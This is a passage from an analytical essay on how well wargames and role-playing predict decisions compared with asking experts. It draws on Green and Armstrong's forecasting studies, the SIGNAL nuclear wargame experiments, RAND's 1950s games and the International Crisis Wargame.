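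Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. The more people who know a fact, the more likely somebody is to mention it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of bringing it up, a fact that all four members of a group know comes up about 76 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one of them knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. People are also more likely to remember points that favour their current choice, and they feel they are supposed to argue for it.

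The researchers arranged some groups so that half the members would lean towards B and half towards C, expecting the disagreement to bring out more of the facts about A. These groups chose A no more often than the others. This gives some reason to doubt that a wargame will pool its players' knowledge simply because they take opposing sides, though arguing over candidates is different from having to act against an opponent.

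In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on what everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared free discussion with a procedure in which members advocated different options. The advocacy groups discussed more shared and unshared information. This gives some support to assigning roles, but discussing more facts does not guarantee a better decision.

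A seminar game where twelve people discuss a crisis around one table is close to the situation that Stasser and Titus studied, and it could easily fail to reveal a hidden profile. A game with separate teams and written moves might do better. If only the insurer knows that cover lapses after a shot, she doesn't have to bring it up in a crowded discussion, because her team has to write down what it does after the shot. Once it withdraws cover, the others see the port empty. This depends on the designers having given somebody the insurers' role. Without that role, the insurer might spend the day playing a naval officer and keep the most important fact to herself.

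Interviewing players compares best with running a wargame in cases like this one. An interviewer who sees each of the four players alone and asks for every reason on both sides will collect all six, without having to foresee them and without any discussion to distort them. A wargame that only pools facts is probably an expensive way to do it.

### Teams that cannot see each other's plans

Thomas Schelling, who defended crisis games against Levine, conceded a good deal to the critics. In a 1987 essay, excerpted at length by Conversable Economist, he says that games motivate people, make minds work faster, and let officials try out policies or mock their own government without being held to it. But he says none of these attractions is a reason, in principle, why ordinary analysis could not produce the same insights.

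Schelling thought that only one quality set games apart, which is that an opponent can do something the player would never have thought of. No one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

This is true, but it is a reason to involve a second person, who need not be an opponent in a game. The ally's planner could ask a colleague to write two pages on how the neighbour might defeat her plan, and the colleague might well think of something she had not. Any advantage games have over this must come from how they organise people.

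Schelling had described that organisation in his 1964 reply to Levine. The blog A Horse of Peas quotes his definition of a game, which requires "at least two separate decision centers". Neither centre can listen to the other's planning, see all of its intelligence or know directly everything it has decided, so a tabletop exercise in which everyone hears everything is not a game. Schelling argued that this arrangement produces things that one person or a team working together cannot, such as misperception, bargaining, dares and uncertainty about what the other side has already done.

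In another playing of the island game, the teams might misread each other. Someone on the ally's team proposes sinking an inspection ship. The team argues for twenty minutes, rejects the idea and sends escorts instead, which its members regard as a moderate choice. The neighbour's team, which hasn't heard that argument, sees warships approaching and widens its inspection zone to keep them at a distance, which it considers defensive. The ally's team sees only that the zone has grown, and concludes that moderation has failed. Each team has become more hostile because of a move that the other meant as restraint.

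A single analyst would struggle to reproduce this, because she knows what both sides intend. Schelling compared the problem to a picture with a face hidden in it. The person who drew the picture can't judge how hard the face is to find, because he can't stop seeing it, so he has to show it to someone else. Schelling had a similar experience with *The Strategy of Conflict*, his book on bargaining and threats. In the 1980 preface, he recalls an experienced scholar who had learned from the book an idea so basic that Schelling had not realised it needed explaining.

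The analogy is a good one, and it also suggests a simpler method than a game. The artist needs only one viewer and a few minutes to find out how hard a face is to see. Similarly, the ally's planners could send their draft announcement to three people who know only what the neighbour knows, and ask them what they think it means. That would catch a badly worded message, but it wouldn't show how the neighbour's reply would be misread in turn, or what either side would do after several such mistakes. The case for using a game is stronger for those questions.

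Canyon (2026), in *Diagnosing Strategic Miscalculation with Epistemic Wargaming*, thinks that ordinary competitive games miss a deeper kind of error. An organisation can respond sensibly to every move and still fail because it is paying attention to the wrong contest. He proposes games that focus on how such miscalculation forms rather than on winning. His proposal is not yet evidence that the method works.

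Misreadings are also harder to provoke than Schelling's theory might suggest. In GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986*, he described the Berlin crisis games he had helped run in the early 1960s. The control team fed both sides false information about each other to try to make them more aggressive, but this rarely worked.

### What people do when they have to choose

In the ladder game, both players climbed higher than they had forecast, but each kept to his original rule. Real people may abandon their rules once they have to act. If they do, a questionnaire that collects everyone's rules can produce a wrong answer, even if someone combines the rules carefully.

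In one game that Schelling described to GBH, American, British, French and German participants tested an agreement that divided a crisis into set stages, with decisions made in advance for each. Anyone who wanted to know what these governments would do in stage two could have found the answer in the document. After about two and a half days of play, everybody agreed that the agreement had mainly changed what they argued about. Instead of arguing about what to do next, they argued about which stage they were in, using the same arguments as before.

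This is one of the more convincing examples of a conclusion that came from play. The participants had a written procedure meant to settle certain decisions beforehand, and they agreed afterwards that it had not settled them. A sceptical lawyer might have spotted the problem by reading the text, but nobody seems to have asked one. We also have only Schelling's recollection, from about 25 years later.

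He also learned from Berlin that speed often mattered more than strength. The players were trying to get into a position where the other side would have to make the next dangerous move. A platoon could do that if it arrived within a day, but a government that missed that chance would need a company, and after three days an even larger force.

The emotional pressure of a game may change people's choices too. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint of RAND's social scientists to the realism of their games, which engaged players' emotions as the mathematicians' more abstract games did not. If that is right, the same person might recommend a nuclear strike in a seminar and refuse to order one in a realistic game. But the two kinds of game also had different players, which could explain the difference in restraint instead.

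Schelling had expected it to be easy to design games that escalated to the brink of nuclear war, but in "many, many games" the players rarely came close to using nuclear weapons. That surprised him, but it may not have surprised the players. He thought senior American officials were too cautious to behave recklessly even in a game, and that they assumed the Soviets were much the same. Most of those officials might have said no if asked beforehand whether they would use nuclear weapons over Berlin.

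In that case, Schelling learned something new from the games about American officials, namely their own opinions, but very little about the Soviet Union. To find out whether choosing under pressure brings players any closer to what real leaders do, researchers would have to compare people who play with similar people who are only asked about the same conflict, using one whose real outcome is known.

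## Do people who act out a conflict predict it better than experts who are asked?

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and Kesten Green, who began this work at Victoria University of Wellington, have made this comparison many times. They disguise a real conflict and describe it to two groups. One group predicts what the parties decided. The other takes the parties' roles and argues it out, and the researchers treat their decision as a forecast. Green and Armstrong call this simulated interaction. Unaided judgement is a prediction someone makes by reading about the conflict and thinking about it, without any formal method.

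Most people in one survey did not expect acting out a conflict to help much in predicting it. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) reports that he and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate different forecasting methods would be. They told respondents that guessing would be right 28 per cent of the time. The median answers were 30 per cent for novices using unaided judgement, 40 per cent for novices acting out the conflict and 50 per cent for experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

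### Selling refrigerators in a supermarket

*Role Playing* (Armstrong 2001) describes a 1961 plan by the Philco Corporation to sell large household appliances through a supermarket chain. Customers paying for an appliance in monthly instalments would get a discount equal to 5 per cent of their supermarket receipts, so $100 of groceries would take $5 off that month's payment. Philco and the chain would split the cost. The chain could accept the plan, accept a limited version or reject it.

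Armstrong typically ran these tests with four people in an 80-minute session. He divided them at random into pairs, and each pair forecast one conflict and acted out another. To make a forecast, the pair read the description and had to agree on the most likely decision from the list. In the role play, one pair represented Philco and the other represented the supermarket chain. They read and prepared for 20 minutes, then met at a conference table that stood in for the chain's headquarters. When they reached a deal or ran out of time, the pairs separated, and each person wrote down the decision, or what it would have been if the talks had continued.

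The real chain accepted the plan. Role players accepted it in 75 per cent of 12 forecasts, while people using unaided judgement predicted this in only 3 per cent of 37. Picking an option at random would have been right a third of the time. The real partnership later went badly, but nobody had asked the role players to predict that.

Since the same people cannot both play and not play, the comparison relies on random allocation. The forecasters and role players came from the same pool, so on average they should have known equally little about selling refrigerators.

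### Eight conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, took four conflicts from Armstrong's work and added two of his own, a steel company's investment decision and a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. He emailed 558 game theorists, 21 of whom sent back forecasts. On the five conflicts in which opposing parties dealt with each other, the game theorists were right 28 per cent of the time and students using unaided judgement 27 per cent. Forecasts from simulated interaction, in which people act out the conflict, were right 61 per cent of the time.

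He then added a takeover battle between two telephone companies, an employee's grievance about her pay grade, and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked specialists to forecast decisions in the same eight conflicts. They sent employment disputes to experts in industrial relations, for example, and all eight conflicts to experts in conflict management.

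The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. A forecast counts as correct if it was the option closest to what happened, and the averages weight each conflict equally.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students, asked | Specialists, asked | Game theorists, asked | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
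| Philco and the supermarket | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over water | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 62 |
| Number of forecasts | | 354 | 106 | 101 | 105 |

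The guessing column gives the chance that a random pick is right, which depends only on the number of options listed. The artists' case had six options, so the chance is one in six, and the average chance over the eight lists is 28 per cent. The students' Philco score is higher than in Armstrong's original test because Green later collected more forecasts and gave half marks for an answer that covered two options.

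Simulated interaction did better than every other group on all eight conflicts. If it were no better than asking game theorists, the chance of it doing better on all eight would be about 1 in 256.

The specialists did little better than the students. Green and Armstrong used a smaller set of 169 student forecasts for their own comparison, and these were right 29 per cent of the time. Long experience did not help either. Specialists with less than five years in conflict management were right 36 per cent of the time, and those with more were right 29 per cent.

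### Students had no expertise to hand back

Nearly all the role players were students with no special knowledge of steel, nursing or the Euphrates, and similar students who were simply asked for predictions did about as well as guessing. The correct predictions from the role plays therefore cannot have been restated expert opinions, which is what critics say wargame reports contain.

It is less clear whether the answers were new to the role players, because nobody recorded what each of them expected before the meeting. But only 5 per cent of the student forecasts in the artists' case picked the real outcome, so most of the role players who reached it had probably not foreseen it.

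Players may disbelieve their own result. Green describes an exercise at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, in which executives acted out how rival generators would behave in a new wholesale market. The executives ignored the result because it was so far from what they thought rivals would and should do. According to one of the company's managers, the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost." This is one manager's recollection, but if it is accurate, the exercise predicted rivals' behaviour correctly and its players still did not believe it.

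Armstrong's longest-running case shows a similar gap between what people say they would do and what they choose in a group. In 1977 he described how the Upjohn company responded to pressure from the US drug regulator to withdraw its drug Panalba. In his version, an unbiased group of scientists had unanimously found against the drug. Eighty-three groups acted as Upjohn's board and had 45 minutes to choose one of five responses, from destroying the stock to fighting the ban in court and in politics. None withdrew the drug, and 76 per cent chose to fight, as Upjohn did. Among 71 people Armstrong asked what they would do as individuals, only 2 per cent said they would fight.

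Arthur Brief and colleagues came closer to testing how well asking people predicts the decision in the same case. They asked 44 people to imagine being a board member who could not attend the meeting and had to send in a vote, and 39 per cent voted to withdraw the drug. At that rate, if members simply voted, a majority would favour withdrawal on roughly a quarter of seven-member boards. But when Brief's participants met and played the board, no board withdrew the drug, so asking people to imagine the role had not predicted what they would do together.

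Panalba isn't in the table because its role play didn't include the regulator or the patients. Armstrong (2002) removed it from Green's results for the same reason in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. It was also the only conflict on which game theorists beat the role players, by 84 per cent to 76, and removing it cut the game theorists' average from 37 per cent to 28. Armstrong had already separated cases with and without interaction in his 2001 chapter, so he had a principled reason to exclude Panalba, but he did so after seeing the scores. With Panalba included, simulated interaction still beat the game theorists by 64 per cent to 37.

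### Was it the acting, or only the instructions?

Role players read a description of their role, and that information alone might have improved their forecasts. Armstrong checked this by giving the role descriptions to 48 pairs of forecasters in the Philco and artists' cases. He asked them to discuss the conflict from the decision-makers' point of view and then predict the outcome. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the descriptions.

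Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested the same idea on a larger scale. Advisers often tell people in a conflict to put themselves in the other side's shoes, which Green and Armstrong call role thinking. It involves the same change of perspective as acting out the conflict, but without other people. They collected forecasts about nine conflicts, 101 from 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. The experts were right 31 per cent of the time and the novices 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Simulated interaction was right 60 per cent of the time on the same conflicts.

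This suggests the interaction mattered. As in the ladder game, each role player had to supply only one side of the exchange, while a role thinker had to imagine both.

Some of the gain from simulated interaction might come from having more people work on the problem, since a role-thinking forecast usually comes from one person. Armstrong's paired forecasters make this less likely, because they talked the conflict over and still did badly. But discussing what a supermarket might do doesn't put people under the same pressure as having to answer Philco's offer before the session ends.

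A critic could also object that the forecasters were poorly questioned, since they only read a page or so and chose from a list. Green and Armstrong tried to improve the questioning by asking one group of students to imagine 100 similar conflicts and say how many would end in each way. Earlier research had suggested that people judge better when they think about a whole class of cases. This group was right 33 per cent of the time, the same as students who just picked the likeliest decision. Game theorists who spent more than 40 minutes on a conflict did little better than those who spent less than 25.

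One method that did improve experts' forecasts was a disciplined way of drawing on similar past conflicts, proposed by Green and Armstrong (2004) in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. Experts who used it on the eight conflicts were right 45 per cent of the time, which closes a bit less than half of the gap between unaided experts and simulated interaction. Asking experts in a better way can therefore recover part of the advantage of acting out a conflict, and the earlier comparison with unaided judgement overstates that advantage.

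These procedures also did not ask each side separately how it would answer every possible move, which is how the interviewer in the ladder game found the right answer. Critics who make the strong claim, that careful questioning would always do as well, could say they mean that kind of interview. They would then need evidence that someone can do it for a real conflict at a reasonable cost.

### Eight chosen conflicts

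There were only eight cases, and the researchers chose them. Armstrong himself saw that this could bias the comparison. Researchers are drawn to interesting cases, which are often interesting because their outcomes surprised people, and a surprising outcome puts anyone relying on ordinary judgement at a disadvantage.

In the table, students who were asked to predict the artists' and Philco cases did much worse than guessing, which suggests that the descriptions misled them. But the result holds without those two conflicts, as the students' average rises to 38 per cent and that of simulated interaction to 65 per cent.

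Armstrong and Green each looked for this bias by comparing easy conflicts with hard ones. In Green's version, simulated interaction cut the game theorists' errors by 49 per cent on the four conflicts they found easiest and by 45 per cent on the four hardest, so the gain was not confined to the surprising cases in the sample. The comparison does not cover ordinary conflicts that nobody thought worth studying, where an experienced negotiator might be right nine times out of ten and acting out the conflict could add little.

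Four of the disputes ended in agreement or concession: the supermarket said yes, the Dutch government gave in to the artists, the nurses settled for a compromise and Syria released more water. Students with nothing at stake may find it easy to agree, which would make their forecasts look good whenever the real parties also agreed. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the football forecasts correctly predicted a strike.

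Armstrong's own experience is also evidence against it. He was one of the negotiators when the International Institute of Forecasters tried to get better terms for its journal from the publisher John Wiley. He was confident of a deal, but the talks failed. He later asked other people to forecast the outcome, and 88 per cent of their forecasts were also wrong. When role players acted out the talks, 42 per cent of the 24 resulting forecasts were of no agreement. Armstrong regretted not having tried role playing before the negotiation.

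None of the eight conflicts ended in a war, though, and only Iraq and Syria came close to one. The method's 90 per cent score on that case is little evidence of how well it would predict what happens when governments do go to war.

### Known outcomes and ready-made lists

Most of the conflicts were over before anyone forecast them. A participant who recognised a case could have remembered the result, but the disguises seem to have worked. One student recognised the steel company but could not recall its decision.

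Writers who know how a conflict ended can also let that knowledge affect their description. The football case is the least open to this problem, because Armstrong based his description on reports published on 1 February 1982, before negotiations had begun, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed his forecast of a strike on 8 July, well before the players walked out. Green also listed the options for the nurses before their dispute was settled. The principal negotiators for both sides co-operated with his research, and one of them later judged his description fair and accurate.

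For the other six conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of options afterwards. Everyone chose from the same list, so this does not obviously favour one method, but the researchers had already done part of the forecasters' work by making sure the right answer was on it. However, when Green asked five people to compare the options with the real outcomes, a majority thought that no option fully matched what had happened in the nurses', water or pay-grade cases.

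He therefore had the same five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1. Acting scored only 29 per cent in the artists' case, but it looks better by this measure because 13 of the 14 role plays ended with the government conceding everything or nearly everything.

Armstrong and Green describe the football case differently, and neither discusses the difference. Armstrong's chapter lists three options and says that role playing led to a strike 60 per cent of the time. Green lists four options, three of which are strikes of different lengths, and counts only a long strike as correct. If Armstrong's 60 per cent covers strikes of any length, the game theorists did better than the role players, since 88 per cent of the game theorists predicted some kind of strike. Leaving this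 conflict out barely changes the averages.

There may also be fewer independent role plays than the table suggests. In Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, Armstrong says that 352 students acted out the first five conflicts. Green used 280 people for the steel and nursing cases, which leaves 72 for the other three. Those three produced 36 forecasts, but each session took four people, so 72 students could fill only 18 sessions. Each session seems to have counted as two forecasts, one from each side. If so, the Philco result rests on about six negotiations, not 12. Armstrong says that two forecasts from the same session would be highly correlated, so the percentages would be the same but less certain.

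### Researchers who favour the method

Green and Armstrong ran or supervised these tests of simulated interaction, a method they recommend. Armstrong also supplied much of the data for Green's first study. He expected reviewers to reject such surprising results, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive objections. The journal then published Armstrong's favourable commentary on the paper.

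He argued there that the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, knew their names would appear in print and could take as long as they liked, whereas many of the role players were students in a class. That is a fair point about motivation, but it doesn't rule out smaller influences, such as a researcher describing the role play with more enthusiasm than the questionnaire.

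Green reports that two other commentaries, *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models* by Erev, Roth and colleagues (2002) and a separate one by Paul Goodwin, questioned the choice of conflicts, suggesting that game theorists might do better on some types than on others. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that the commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion, but he also tested the suggestion. He looked up which kinds of conflict game theorists had tried to forecast in their published work, and chose the takeover, the pay grade and the water dispute to match. The game theorists scored 39 per cent on these three, up from 26 per cent on the earlier five, but simulated interaction scored 63 per cent.

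Another objection is that the game theorists hardly used game theory. Green had five students rate the game theorists' explanations from 0 to 10 for how much they applied it, and the average was 2.2. This weakens the study as a test of game theory, and Green accepts that nobody has yet tested formal models in this way. It matters much less for the dispute about wargames, because the critics' alternative to a game is the opinion of knowledgeable people, which the game theorists provided.

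Armstrong invited researchers who believed in game theory to repeat the work, and said that game theorists had not answered his appeals for suitable conflicts. If sceptics repeated the work and got the same result, that would add more confidence than another study by the same two people. Later research on related questions can't replace such a test. In 2022, for example, Konstantia Litsiou and colleagues compared judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects, but whether a megaproject succeeds is not a decision that two opponents negotiate.

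### From a conference table to a policy game

The conflicts in these studies were small. Most had two parties, one decision to make and a description that took only a few minutes to read, and the role players usually finished within an hour or so. The island game is larger, with three teams, several rounds and an adjudicator who can add events such as a warning shot.

Armstrong expected role-playing to lose its advantage as the number of parties to a conflict grows, and he compared one such case with opinion polls. Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of power will nominate for US president, playing delegates from many states and interest groups. From 1936 to 1984 the conventions picked the right candidate 8 times out of 12, the same record as picking whoever led the opinion polls at about the same time.

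Still, having more role-players does not always make the predictions inaccurate. Ten students played the managers in each run of the steel company case, and they were right 59 per cent of the time. But the managers all worked for the same company and had only one investment to decide on, which is much simpler than a crisis in which three governments can each do something unexpected.

Organisers also tend to run a policy game only once. A single simulated interaction was wrong 38 per cent of the time, even on the kind of conflict that suits the method best. Green got much better results by taking the most common decision across all the sessions on a conflict, which was right in seven cases out of eight. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half of them using a second, independently written description of the conflict, and thinks money is better spent on additional cheap role plays than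 on making a single one more realistic.

Policy games also tend to produce findings that Green had no way to score. He could score whether the supermarket said yes, but not whether players noticed something that wasn't on the list, such as insurers closing a port. Armstrong suggests that role players who aren't given a list might come up with outcomes that experts had not considered. He didn't test that, but such outcomes are much closer to what the sponsors of policy games are paying for.

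## Does the answer change with the method or with the players?

Green and Armstrong could mark forecasts right or wrong because they knew how each conflict had ended. Nobody can do that for a game about a nuclear war that has not happened, but researchers can compare the game with a survey about the same situation. If people give the same answers in both, the game added little on those questions. Researchers can also run similar games with different kinds of players. If the outcomes differ, the players' own beliefs may be the reason.

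Organisers usually run a policy game only once, which makes both comparisons hard. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, addressed this with experimental wargaming, in which researchers run the same game many times, varying one feature at random and holding everything else constant, as a medical trial does with a drug. In Reddie and Goldblum's game, fixed rules replace the human adjudicator and software records every move.

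### The same question, played and asked

Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Some strategists think leaders would be more tempted to use a smaller weapon, because it kills fewer civilians. Others think small weapons help prevent war, because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat to use one.

In their game, SIGNAL, three people play online, each running an invented country on a map of hexagons. They score points over five rounds for building towns and bases, gathering resources and not losing territory. In each round, players put tokens on the map and lay cards face down, which shows their rivals what type of action they may be planning, though the tokens can be bluffs. The players then decide which of their cards to use.

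Two of the three countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, their nuclear weapons were all high-yield, each permanently destroying six hexagons. In another 216 games, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and a weapon whose electromagnetic pulse disables one hexagon's infrastructure.

In the survey, 208 people advised the leader of an invented state through a three-stage crisis: a rival's plan for a military base in a neighbouring country, a cyber attack from an unknown source, and a nuclear threat. The researchers varied the weapons at random, as in the game, and respondents could recommend any number of the listed responses.

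The table converts the study's regression results into percentages.

| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Low-yield and pulse weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon | 73 | 73 |
| Games in which anyone used a high-yield weapon | 71 | 69 |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33 | 64 |
| Survey respondents who recommended high-yield use | 33 | 20 |

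The 73 and 71 per cent in the first column should be identical because those games had only high-yield weapons, so one is probably slightly off. The paper's text also gives a smaller survey effect than its table, which would lower the 64 per cent to 60. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result.

In both the game and the survey, people used small weapons partly in place of large ones. High-yield use fell by 13 percentage points in the survey and by 2 in the game. The fall in the game could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the two estimates. A sponsor interested only in this substitution would have done better with the survey, which gave a clearer answer and needed 208 people instead of three players for each of 425 games.

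The survey and the game gave different results on the main question. Survey respondents were far more likely to recommend nuclear use when they had small nuclear weapons to choose from, while in the game having them made almost no difference. Reddie and Goldblum describe both results as pointing towards more nuclear use. But the game showed only a 2 per cent increase in the odds, with a margin of error many times larger, so it isn't good evidence of a change in either direction. The difference between the two results is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

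### Why the answers differed

Reddie had already offered a reason in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks of nuclear conflict* (2019). He says that someone who reads a scenario and writes a response has "no skin in the game", because they can't win or lose anything by their answer. A SIGNAL player who fires a missile has to deal with the other side's reply.

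The survey gives this some support. Respondents could tick a nuclear option along with several milder ones, so ticking it committed them to very little. When they ranked their recommendations, about 9 per cent of those with only high-yield weapons put nuclear use first, compared with 15 per cent of those who also had the smaller weapons, and that difference could be chance. Having the smaller weapons seems to have led more people to include nuclear use among their recommendations than to rank it first.

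This also supports the critics of wargames. If the effect shrinks when respondents have to commit to one recommendation, a survey that allowed only one might have given nearly the same answer as the game. Reddie and Goldblum showed that SIGNAL produced a different answer from their survey, which is easier than showing that asking people could not have produced the same answer.

There is some evidence that players in SIGNAL did more than act out their opinions. In the survey, people aged 30 or over were much less likely than younger people to recommend nuclear use, and moderates and conservatives were more likely to recommend it than liberals. Neither age nor politics clearly predicted who would use nuclear weapons first in the game. If players had simply acted on their opinions, we would expect the traits that went with those opinions to predict their moves. Age and politics are rough stand-ins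 for beliefs, though. Who was playing also still mattered somewhat, since women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first.

Reddie and Goldblum assigned the weapons at random, but they don't report randomly assigning people to the game or the survey, a weakness that Green and Armstrong's comparison did not have. The two scenarios were also only roughly alike, since nobody in the survey was trying to build towns. Either problem could account for part of the difference.

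Lakkaraju and Reddie describe two more versions of SIGNAL. A board game keeps the fixed rules but lets players talk across the table, and a tabletop exercise has a control team decide the outcomes. Asking the same question in all four versions would help show whether the scoring, the conversation or the control team's decisions change people's answers.

### A different answer is not necessarily a better one

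When a game and a survey disagree, something about the game has changed what people say or do, so the game did more than repeat the survey's answers. The disagreement doesn't show which answer is closer to what would happen in the world.

The survey estimated that giving governments low-yield weapons raises the chance of nuclear use in a crisis by 31 percentage points, while the game estimated no increase. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so there is no record to show which estimate is closer to the truth. The survey would be much closer if the real increase were 25 points, and the game would be if it were 3.

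A quirk in a game's rules can also produce a new answer. SIGNAL's players knew that the game would end after five rounds, so they could use nuclear weapons in the last one without fear of retaliation. When the researchers left out the final round, the share of games with nuclear use fell from 73 per cent to 61 per cent where players had only high-yield weapons. Some of that fall would have happened whichever round they left out, because there was less play to count. But real governments don't know which week of a crisis will be the last, so to the extent that players were exploiting the deadline, their nuclear use was a result of the game's rules.

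Agreement between two methods can also mislead, since they may give the same answer because it is right or because the people in both share a mistake. A game can also match a survey on every question and still reveal something the survey could not record. SIGNAL's players asked each other for promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Some sought protection from a nuclear-armed neighbour, and some made alliances and broke them. The survey's respondents could not bargain like this because they chose from a list of options and had no other players to deal with.

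### Do teams decide differently from individuals?

Players in SIGNAL decided individually, whereas most policy games put people in teams. If teams think differently from individuals, a team game could produce different results from a survey even without an opponent.

Political scientists have run experiments comparing groups with individuals on several well-known biases in foreign-policy decisions. The groups were just as biased as the individuals. Whether a group had a leader or its members decided as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

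This counts against the hope that team discussion will correct members' errors. If a survey shows that a biased way of presenting a crisis sways individuals, it will probably sway a team in a wargame too, so organisers learn little about that bias by paying for the team.

But a group can be exactly as biased as its members and still make a different choice. In the Panalba case, a sizeable minority of individuals voted to withdraw the drug, but no board did. The experiments on bias measured how far a particular influence shifted people's decisions, while the Panalba studies measured the decisions themselves. The people in the Panalba meetings also had a company to defend, which may have affected them more than being in a group did.

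### RAND's two Cold War games

The best-known contrast between groups of players comes from RAND in the mid-1950s, where the mathematicians' game repeatedly escalated to the use of nuclear weapons and the social scientists' game never did. John Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reconstructs both games from the archives and shows that they differed in much more than their players.

In the mathematicians' version, the players jointly managed 19 countries with simple economies based on five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, organise sabotage and go to war under fixed rules. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgement to be used in building the model, not in playing the game, and he described a player as "something like an analogue computer". One game opened with the United States and the Soviet Union dropping hydrogen bombs on each other. The player running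 the Middle East then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two imaginary years and ended in atomic war.

The social scientists thought this was ridiculous and designed their own game. Teams played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. A separate group, called Nature, introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines or the deaths of important people. They played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last game lasted a month, and three senior American diplomats took part.

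| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Mostly mathematicians, with one political scientist | Mostly area specialists, later joined by diplomats |
| Role | A centre of power controlling several countries | The leadership of a government |
| Adjudication | Fixed rules | Referees' judgement |
| Other sides' moves | Largely visible | Secret unless the referees revealed them |
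| Result | Nuclear war more than once | No nuclear use in four games |

With this many differences, the contrast can't show that mathematicians are quicker than social scientists to start a nuclear war. If Emery is right that the realism of the social scientists' game explains the difference in behavior, the two groups might have behaved similarly in the same game.

A simpler explanation may be the mathematicians' rules, which set the damage from a hydrogen bomb in advance. At the lower levels of the surviving table, a country that struck first destroyed 50 per cent of the target's capital and 30 per cent of its population. A country that had already been hit that year destroyed only 30 per cent and 15 per cent when it struck back. Emery cites this table to show how the designers turned an uncertain catastrophe into fixed numbers. The table also gave players a good reason to attack first,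 so even someone with no enthusiasm for nuclear war could have opened with hydrogen bombs.

The social scientists' rules may instead have encouraged restraint. Referees judged whether each move was feasible, and could refuse one that seemed unreasonable given a country's history. Emery doesn't report that they ever stopped a nuclear attack, but players who expect a referee to question a drastic move may not propose it. One of the referees, Hans Speier, had also helped create the game. So the restraint in the game could reflect the beliefs of its designers and referees as well as those of its players.

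RAND could have separated these influences by having each division play the other's game. Emery reports no such swap, but later games at MIT are a partial substitute. A RAND social scientist took the format there, and it spread to new players, including diplomats, military officers and civilian strategists. Reid Pauly later studied 26 of these games, played between 1958 and 1972, and found that only two crossed the nuclear threshold. The restraint continued with new players, which suggests that the format mattered. Pauly also found that elite players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than others were, so the players seem to have mattered too. But Reddie and Goldblum cite work by Joshua Kertzer that found little difference between how elites and other people behave.

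The social scientists' games also allow a rough comparison between what players said elsewhere and what they did in the game. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote in 1958 that players who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in classrooms or in print usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised, so a survey of their published views would have predicted their moves badly. They also tended to judge real foreign policy decisions differently afterwards.

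This is one of the better pieces of evidence that a game can do more than reflect its players' existing opinions. But it rests on Davison's impression, and he doesn't count how many players changed. Published opinions are also a poor substitute for careful questioning, because people sometimes argue in public for policies they doubt in private. Emery gives the example of RAND's Albert Wohlstetter, who became famous for warning how easily nuclear deterrence could fail but is said never to have really believed that a Soviet nuclear attack was likely. A good interviewer might have brought out the same caution that Davison saw in play.

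### One crisis, 115 teams

An ideal test of whether players matter would keep the game fixed and change only who plays it. The International Crisis Wargame comes closer to this than the RAND games did. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from 580 players in 115 teams, who played the same crisis at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand.

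Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. In the first scenario, its neighbour, Other State, takes over a disputed region. In the second, Other State invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. After discussing each scenario, the team wrote a plan and each member filled in a survey.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. They gave the first group a cyber weapon, which they called an exploit, that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons for a while. They told the second group that Other State had the same kind of weapon against them. The third group faced both conditions, and the fourth faced neither.

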